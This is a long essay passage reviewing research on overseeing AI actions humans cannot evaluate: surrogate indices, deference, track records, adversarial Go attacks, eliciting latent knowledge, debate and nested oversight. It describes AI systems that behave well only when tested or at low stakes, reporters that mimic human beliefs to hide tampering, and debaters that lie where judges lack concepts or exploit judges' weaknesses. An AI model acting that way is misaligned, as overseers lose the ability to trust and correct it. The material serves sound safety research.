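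The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested heart drugs in the late 1980s. People whose hearts produce frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that drugs which suppress the extra beats would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and these patients were then randomly assigned to take that drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients for whom a drug had already succeeded by the early measure.

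After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The trial did not reveal how the drugs killed people. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, so the researchers could learn that the drugs were deadly by counting deaths, without the missing concept. But they had to wait for the deaths, and about 34 of the patients in the first count would probably have lived if they had taken a placebo.

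CAST relied on a single early measure. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which predicts the late result from several early measures and what is known about each person beforehand. An analyst fits the prediction to old records that contain both early and late results, then runs a short experiment and compares the average prediction for people with and without the treatment.

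An index of early results can estimate long-term effects very well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared such an index with actual revenue over 18 months. From the first month on, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from the true effects. Choosing the policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months had no detectable benefit. Companies often use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure.

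*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three conditions that Athey and colleagues rely on. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same known background, who gets the treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows someone's background and early measures, also knowing whether they had the treatment does not help predict their late result. Comparability means that the early measures and background predict the late result in the same way in the old records as in the experiment.

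These conditions can fail for a heart drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that old records show a death rate of 6% among patients with frequent extra beats and 3% among those with few. If a drug moves 75% of patients from frequent to few, the index predicts a death rate of 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 3% = 3.75%. This prediction can be wrong if the drug also harms the heart in ways that the count of extra beats does not reflect, which breaks surrogacy. It can also be wrong if a damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, because suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a hidden common cause like this can break surrogacy even when the treatment's whole effect runs through the early measures. Early results can then improve while late ones get worse, which is called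 the surrogate paradox.

An unfamiliar strategy need not violate unconfoundedness, because the overseer can assign it to cases at random. Surrogacy is much more doubtful, because an action that rests on a concept people lack may work in a way that none of the early measures captures. Adding more early measures helps, but people can only add measures they have thought of.

The old records may also be a poor comparison, since they contain no examples of the new strategy. In Go, for example, a small points lead was safer for AlphaGo than for human players, so an index fitted to human games would have underrated its slack moves. For the same reason, an index fitted to old records would overrate a strategy that looks strong early but fails later.

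Training makes this worse because it favours any action that raises the early measures, whether or not the late result follows. An overseer can guard against this by waiting the full period for a random sample of cases and comparing the index with what happened. But this tests the index only on the strategy the system used at the start of the period. If training on the index has since changed that strategy, the overseer has to start waiting again.

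## Deferring to experts or to the AI itself

An evaluator who cannot judge an action or wait to see how it turns out can still defer, which means accepting the action because of who or what recommends it, without judging the reasons. People defer when they take a medicine because a doctor prescribed it. Go professionals deferred to AlphaGo when they accepted move 37 before anyone could say why it was good. Deference can go too far, as when Kasparov trusted Deep Blue's play enough to resign a position he could probably have drawn.

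Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice who knows too little about a subject to use his own opinions can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He assumes that at least one person understands the question. When no human has the concept behind an AI's action, the AI is the only expert, and some of these kinds of evidence are almost entirely unavailable.

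### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely judge the argument itself, but can sometimes judge how experts perform against each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other cannot answer back, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, because they may only show that someone is a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. This warning also applies to an AI trained on approval, which has had a lot of practice at giving answers people like. When the AI uses concepts people lack, no human rival could answer it, but developers can have a second AI argue against it, an approach called debate.

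Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the authorities themselves consider fundamental. A credential therefore cannot be evidence that a concept is sound if the certifiers lack that concept. Tests that people write for AI systems have the same limit. They can identify systems that do badly on a field's ordinary questions, but a good score provides little evidence about ideas that the test's writers never had.

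Evidence about an adviser's interests is more reliable, because an evaluator who doesn't understand the advice can often still find out what the adviser gains from it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. Part of the gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but a reader who knows nothing about cancer can still use the figures to give a company's report less weight.

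*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That seems too generous, since the companies that build them face both. The behavior rewarded in training matters more. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which should reassure an evaluator who wants to win. Chatbots are rewarded partly for approval, so evaluators should be more careful with answers that please them.

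### Second opinions

Patients who doubt a doctor often ask another one. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this helps. Let H be the claim in question, and suppose that advisers X and Y both believe it. The novice should multiply the odds on H by

When two sources, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, the likelihood ratio for H given both beliefs is [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second factor is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

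If Y is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement also adds none if he follows the guru only 40% of the time, provided he is no more likely to follow when the guru is right. It adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake. A thousand such disciples therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone, and Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group.

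Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if the disciples chose their guru for good reasons. Their number would then be some evidence about the guru, even if none of them had checked what he teaches. This defence gives little reason to count agreement between two AI systems as extra evidence when they resemble each other because their developers used similar methods and text, since neither system chose the other.

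Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far such systems share mistakes. They gave paid raters and two commercial models, Sonnet and Gemini, 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other and about 0.41 with people's errors. The table shows what these correlations would mean for two advisers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time, close to the accuracy that Shi and colleagues found.

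| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 42% | 12% | 78% |
| 0.41 | 52% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 56% | 26% | 68% |
| 1 (copies) | 65% | 35% | 65% |

On these numbers, a second AI's agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 65% to 68%. Some of the correlation probably comes from questions that are hard for everyone, which would also explain why people and models share so many errors.

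Asking a person who lacks the concept would not solve the problem either. Their opinion might be completely independent of the AI's, but it would also be unrelated to the truth, so the second bracket would again equal 1.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to defer to an AI. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority as someone who is in a much better position than you to know about a subject, who is able and prepared to help you know about it, and whom you correctly recognise as such. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Rico Hauswald takes the functional view that what counts is being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so some AI systems may qualify as authorities.

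Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that large language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. The title uses "bullshit" in a philosophical sense, meaning talk that is indifferent to the truth. The title of Hauswald's reply in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective* asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, since people are right to believe a thermometer even though it is indifferent to the truth.

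Scientists rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that philosophers usually think such trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. On that view, it does not extend to opaque AI systems used in research. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is doubtful as a claim about justification, since a chess program's evaluation is good evidence whether or not anyone accepts responsibility for it. The requirement makes more sense as a rule for organisations, because a person who will answer for a system's mistakes has a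 reason to look for them.

Other philosophers look for a middle position. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice about the article adds that AI systems can hold weak authority in certain contexts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori think the comparison with experts was never meant to show that an AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They also think something can be both an instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis, expresses doubt that adjusting such concepts to fit AI does much to settle the important questions. That seems right for evaluators deciding whether to approve an action, because they need to know how often the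 system is wrong and whether it is wrong in this case, regardless of whether it counts as an expert or an authority.

Lange asks what users should do when a system really is more reliable than they are. On one view, called preemptionism, they should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. The argument for it is that an evaluator who sometimes sides with themselves will do worse than one who always defers. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator is independently right 60% of the time. Only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and only the evaluator is right in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 86% of the time.

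But the 60% is an average. Suppose the evaluator is a doctor who knows that this patient has an allergy missing from the records, and that doctors with this kind of knowledge are right 95% of the time. Only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so when they disagree, the doctor should be right about two times in three.

Lange therefore proposes that users treat the AI's output as one reason among their others. They should hold back or reconsider if the question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise they defer, as they would under preemptionism, so the two views differ mainly in how hard users look for an exception.

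Under Lange's rule, the commentators on move 37 should have deferred to the program, and that would have been correct. They would have found no exception to the rule, because their objection added little to what the program had already learned from human games. The rule works less well when an evaluator has to decide whether a question lies outside the validated domain. That requires sorting cases into kinds, and the evaluator may lack the concept for the difference that matters.

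### What a clean record is worth

Track records are the best evidence available to Goldman's novice, and they remain more useful than his other evidence when there are no human experts to consult. Goldman points out that a novice can check answers he could not have worked out himself, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious later. Few people living in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to see. Somebody who makes many such predictions correctly must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine.

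This applies outcome feedback to the adviser instead of the action. The evaluator scores many past actions by their results and uses the total to decide about the next one, whose result nobody has seen. Whether the record justifies that decision depends partly on the number of cases. By the calculation used earlier for a thousand harmless uses, if n actions succeed and none fail, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 successes, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

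The cases also have to be independent. If an AI made its 300 successful decisions while treating only ten patients, and each patient's decisions would all have succeeded or failed together, the evaluator has only ten independent cases. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

For a track record to justify deference, the next case must also be of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system almost never fails on ordinary cases but fails 97% of the time on a rare kind that makes up one case in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is about 0.0097%, and it has a 97% chance of no failures in 300 cases drawn at random. The 1% limit on its failure rate is correct for cases drawn in the same way, but it does not hold when somebody can choose the cases, because they can choose the rare kind every time.

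### A superhuman program that loses to bad Go

Something similar happened to KataGo, the program that players now use to check move 37. KataGo is far stronger than any human, and any novice would trust it based on its record against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

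The trained opponent won without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo reacted too late to save the ring, and its estimate of its chances stayed high until shortly before it lost. The method was simple enough that one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. The trained opponent also won some games against other superhuman programs it had never played before, so if an evaluator had asked several Go programs for second opinions, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

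Wang and colleagues found that the weakness survived in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. A follow-up by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first trained the program on hand-made positions of the dangerous type, the second trained it against a succession of new attackers, and the third replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

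Before the attack, a careful evaluator might have divided Go positions by opening, stage of the game or strength of the opponent, and checked KataGo's record in each group. They would have had no reason to check positions with rings separately. So 3/n is only as reliable as the evaluator's list of kinds of position, and an evaluator who lacks a concept is likely to leave out kinds that matter.

The ring is also a problem for preemptionism, because the program missed something that people can see. A strong player watching the game could have warned that the ring was in danger. But after a decade of learning that odd-looking play by Go programs is usually good, many would have discounted their own judgment in deference to the program and kept quiet, as they might have done when AlphaGo collapsed in game four.

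### When the stakes change

KataGo failed because an opponent steered it into unusual positions. A system could also fail because it behaves differently when more is at stake. If a new clerk handles small payments for a year without a mistake, that is decent evidence that the clerk is careful, but poor evidence about what they would do with access to the company's whole account, because a patient thief would also behave well with small payments.

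By Bayes' rule, the clean record doesn't change the odds between a system that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when little is at stake, because both are equally likely to produce it. If an overseer starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the good system, the odds are still 99 to 1 after three million successes on small matters. The 3/n formula would give a failure rate below 0.0001%, which is right for small matters but could be 10,000 times too low for the first large one.

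This can happen even if the system isn't scheming, because large decisions may come with different documents, different people or more unusual circumstances than small ones. Scheming is harder to deal with, because a system that can recognise tests could behave well during all of them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people should not fully trust AI raters that could scheme and sabotage the rating process. They acknowledge that humans can scheme too. But institutions have far more practice at guarding against human schemers.

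To tell the two kinds of system apart, overseers need evidence from situations that look high-stakes to the system but aren't. They can build such tests, but they have to remove every sign that gives the test away, and they can't remove a sign that depends on a concept they don't have.

### How people use advice they cannot easily check

All this assumes that evaluators defer when they should, but experiments suggest that they mostly follow whatever the AI displays. Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences with trusted labels and an AI fact-checker that searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters.

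To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and recorded how often it gave its most common verdict. When that share was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 71.3%. Combining the raters' verdicts on these sentences with the AI's on the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small gain. The researchers picked the threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller.

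They then showed other raters different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it even when it was wrong, although the researchers had warned them that it might be. Seeing only the quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that assistance, people and the AI together reached 91.3%.

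Practice may explain some of that last gain. The raters who received the quotations worked later than the unassisted group, and many could have done the task before. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combination without assistance reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them worse.

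Shi and colleagues looked for the same benefits on a wider range of tasks, with 416 raters and 35,613 judgments, and found smaller ones. Groups of three raters without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

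| Assistance | Accuracy overall | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller tasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

The overall figures combine a loss and a gain that nearly cancelled. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and people's accuracy on those fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 5.6 points. Their accuracy on the other questions rose by 7.3 points, which raised it by 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ 4.8. People became better at agreeing with the model when it was right, but an overseer could get those correct answers by using the model alone. The reason for asking people was to correct the model when it was wrong, and they became worse at that. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7%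 to 81.2% with the possible answers and to 84.9% with the smaller tasks.

Offering alternatives did not protect people either. On a set of questions about deception, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. They could not see which answer the model preferred, so they were not simply following its preference. The model's wrong answer may have looked better to them than the right one.

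These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused the differences. "Wrong" also refers to the model's answer in a separate test, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not, which may explain why accuracy on one of those datasets fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

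Choosing between the two sources by confidence also worked less well than it had for Jain and colleagues. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. A confidence score is useful here only if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

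Neither group of researchers deliberately gave raters a task that needed a concept they lacked. Sending the doubtful cases to people should work worse on such a task. It worked for Jain and colleagues because people were better than the AI at the sentences the AI was unsure about, and people who lack the concept don't have that advantage. The procedure also doesn't show people the errors that the AI makes with confidence, such as KataGo's error with its ring. Even in the fact-checking study, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences imply that it made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences that were never sent to a person.

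## Having AI systems explain and contest the action

People rarely catch an AI's confident errors on their own, but another AI of similar ability might, and the AI that chose an action may be able to explain its choice. Using AI help to judge AI actions in this way is called amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues want the resulting score to be as good as if the person understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. They give the example of a person who needs such help to rate one of AlphaGo's moves.

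Amplified oversight is a scaled-down version of informed oversight, applied to one action at a time. Informed oversight is Paul Christiano's earlier idea that an overseer should be able to work out everything an AI knows about how good its proposed action is. If overseers always knew this and then always judged correctly, no system could knowingly work against them and still win their approval.

Extra information, such as AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances, does not meet this standard. Shah and colleagues accept that some reasons may be impossible to put into words because they come from patterns in large amounts of data or from concepts that people can learn only by experience. KataGo's developer describes move 37 similarly.

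### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the obvious way to learn an AI's reasons, training it to report them, could fail. Its example is an imaginary security system called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes the camera's view of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

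Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor could not have predicted it correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense.

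Developers could therefore add a part called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every scene that people can label correctly. They differ only when someone has tampered in a way that people can't see, so people can't reliably label the scenes that would distinguish them.

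Labelling errors make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 10,000 scenes and get 1% of them wrong. Training penalises the direct translator 100 times and never penalises the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes. Training therefore favours the simulator, which is the reporter that will fail.

To get better training data, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer happens to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the answer wrong, so training would reject it. But a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws would pass, and it could still miss an attack that relies on transistor physics no human understands.

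That attack relies on a concept people do not have. AI assistants could first teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think the teaching might take far more computing power than training the vault did. They compare the gap to the difference between training a system to predict how proteins fold and training one that can also explain the folding. If the vault's training finds effects faster than the assistants can explain them, there will always be some attacks that people cannot label.

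Their method is to reject a proposal as soon as they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. Such a case doesn't show that real training would produce a human simulator, and they think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would answer hard questions honestly. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since defined the problem formally, using diagrams of how variables influence one another.

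Other proposals try to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data. One received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It compares two worlds in which the camera shows the same video but the diamond is safe in only one. It then rewards a reporter for giving different answers in the two worlds. A human simulator can't do this, because a person would see the same video both times. But a reporter can be sensitive to hidden differences without describing them correctly.

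### Two copies and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method that does not require anyone to trust a single report. One copy of an AI gives an answer, and another copy tries to show the evaluator, who acts as judge, that it is wrong. The copies take turns, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge does not have to find the flaw, only to recognise it when the opponent points it out. In a contract of several thousand pages, for example, the opponent could quote the few lines that defeat the client's purpose.

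*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes only the step where the function calls a library (code that someone else wrote). The author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the software uses a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check the version number.

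Suppose each claim in an argument rests on four smaller claims, and this continues for ten levels. There are then 4¹⁰, or about a million, smallest claims. The judge follows one path down and checks only the claim at the end. If the original claim is false and the steps between levels are sound, every level must contain at least one false claim, and an opponent who knows where the false claims are can lead the judge to one. Debate therefore depends on lies being easier to refute than to get away with. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true.

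In Go, a debate about a move would be a game. One debater claims that Black is winning after move 37, the other answers with a White move, and they continue until the judge can count the score. The judge doesn't need to understand why a fifth-line shoulder hit is good. The result is only as reliable as the two players, and one game is weak evidence about one move, as the calculation of 20,000 games showed.

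Yudkowsky's eleventh-century observer would be a harder judge to satisfy. Two debaters could reduce the question about the air conditioner to whether squeezed air gets hotter, but the observer would still have no opinion without being able to squeeze some air and feel it. So an honest debater can overcome a judge's missing concept only if the argument ends in something the judge can check with concepts they already have.

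### What human judges gained

Most experiments have tested a much easier case. In many of them, the judge has to answer a question about a long story that only the debaters have read. The debaters can support their claims with quotations that the judge knows are accurate. Here the judge lacks information, and a single line from the story may settle the question.

Early results were mixed. According to Shah and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two 2022 studies with human debaters limited to one or two turns each. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped weaker models and people to judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. By contrast, *Confirmation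 bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more with a stronger adviser arguing alone, so their accuracy fell.

Two recent studies compared debate with a single adviser when people already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical views on factual claims about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again.

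| Study | Judges received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One adviser who disagreed with them | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

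Debate did better than a single adviser in both studies, which is useful evidence against the ordinary practice of showing evaluators one AI's case for its own answer. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. They started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If so, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 57.6% accuracy after the debate is only one and a half standard errors above guessing. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it may not have left the judges much more accurate than guessing.

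Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% had a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily have produced it.

AI judges gained less from reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. AI judges matter because developers who train on millions of outputs can't pay people to judge them all.

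None of these judges clearly lacked a concept. Anyone can understand the claim that airlines once flew passengers faster than sound without knowing whether it is true. A better test is a 2024 study by Rein, in which models debated about code in front of people with no coding experience. Shah and colleagues describe its findings as mostly negative. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker AI judge directly.

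A modest average gain can also hide a problem for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest side wins 65% of debates on four fifths of questions but only 30% on the rest, which need a concept the judge lacks. The honest side then wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 30% = 58% of debates overall, about what Carro and colleagues found. A system that can tell the two kinds of question apart gets more reward by lying on the questions that need the missing concept and telling the truth on the others. So the honest side needs to win more than half the time on every kind of question that the system can recognise.

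So far, researchers have found signs of both good and bad effects in training. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues showed in 2026 that training with debate produced less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI-supplied scores. In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained models with a weaker AI judge. The models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, known as judge hacking.

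### Persuading people without being right

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a judge will side with the truth when both debaters are equally persuasive. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average amount given per person by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

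The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they moved people, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

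These conversations differ from debate because the policies had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was not an error, and because nobody was there to contradict the persuader. A debate's designers can also remove the advantage of volume by limiting length, as Carro and colleagues did with 100 words per turn. But a limit only makes the two debaters equal and does not favour the honest one. If people respond to accurate and inaccurate claims alike, the judge's choice is weak evidence of the truth.

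In the experiments with stories, verified quotations gave the honest debater an advantage, because a story usually contains lines that support the truth and a dishonest debater can't make up others. This probably explains why Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, since persuasiveness there included skill at finding the decisive line. When the judge has nothing to check, persuasiveness may depend mostly on volume and presentation. An honest debater who has to explain a concept in 100 words may even be at a disadvantage, because a dishonest one can lie using concepts the judge already has.

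### A wider gap between the AI and the judge

A judge can learn little from debaters who know no more than the judge does, while much stronger debaters may be able to mislead the judge without anyone noticing. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as this gap in ability widens. They used four games, including debate and a game in which one side hides malicious code and the other looks for it. They rated ability with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven.

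Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a weaker system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed capability gap, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

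An invented example shows why nesting helps and why it eventually stops helping. Suppose an oversight game gives the overseer an advantage worth 600 Elo points. For a gap of g points, the overseer then succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((g − 600)/400)).

A single overseer facing a system 800 points stronger succeeds 24% of the time. If two overseers in a chain face gaps of 400 points each, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four overseers facing gaps of 200 points each, all succeed 68% of the time. If the total gap is 1,600 points, eight overseers facing 200 points each all succeed 47% of the time. These figures assume that the overseers fail independently. If every system in the chain lacks the same concept, adding more won't help.

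An Elo rating also combines different kinds of weakness in one number. Two judges could have the same rating, one because they are slow and the other because they lack a concept, and debate would probably help the slow judge more.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An attentive judge can still fail if the honest debater can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in 2020, when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

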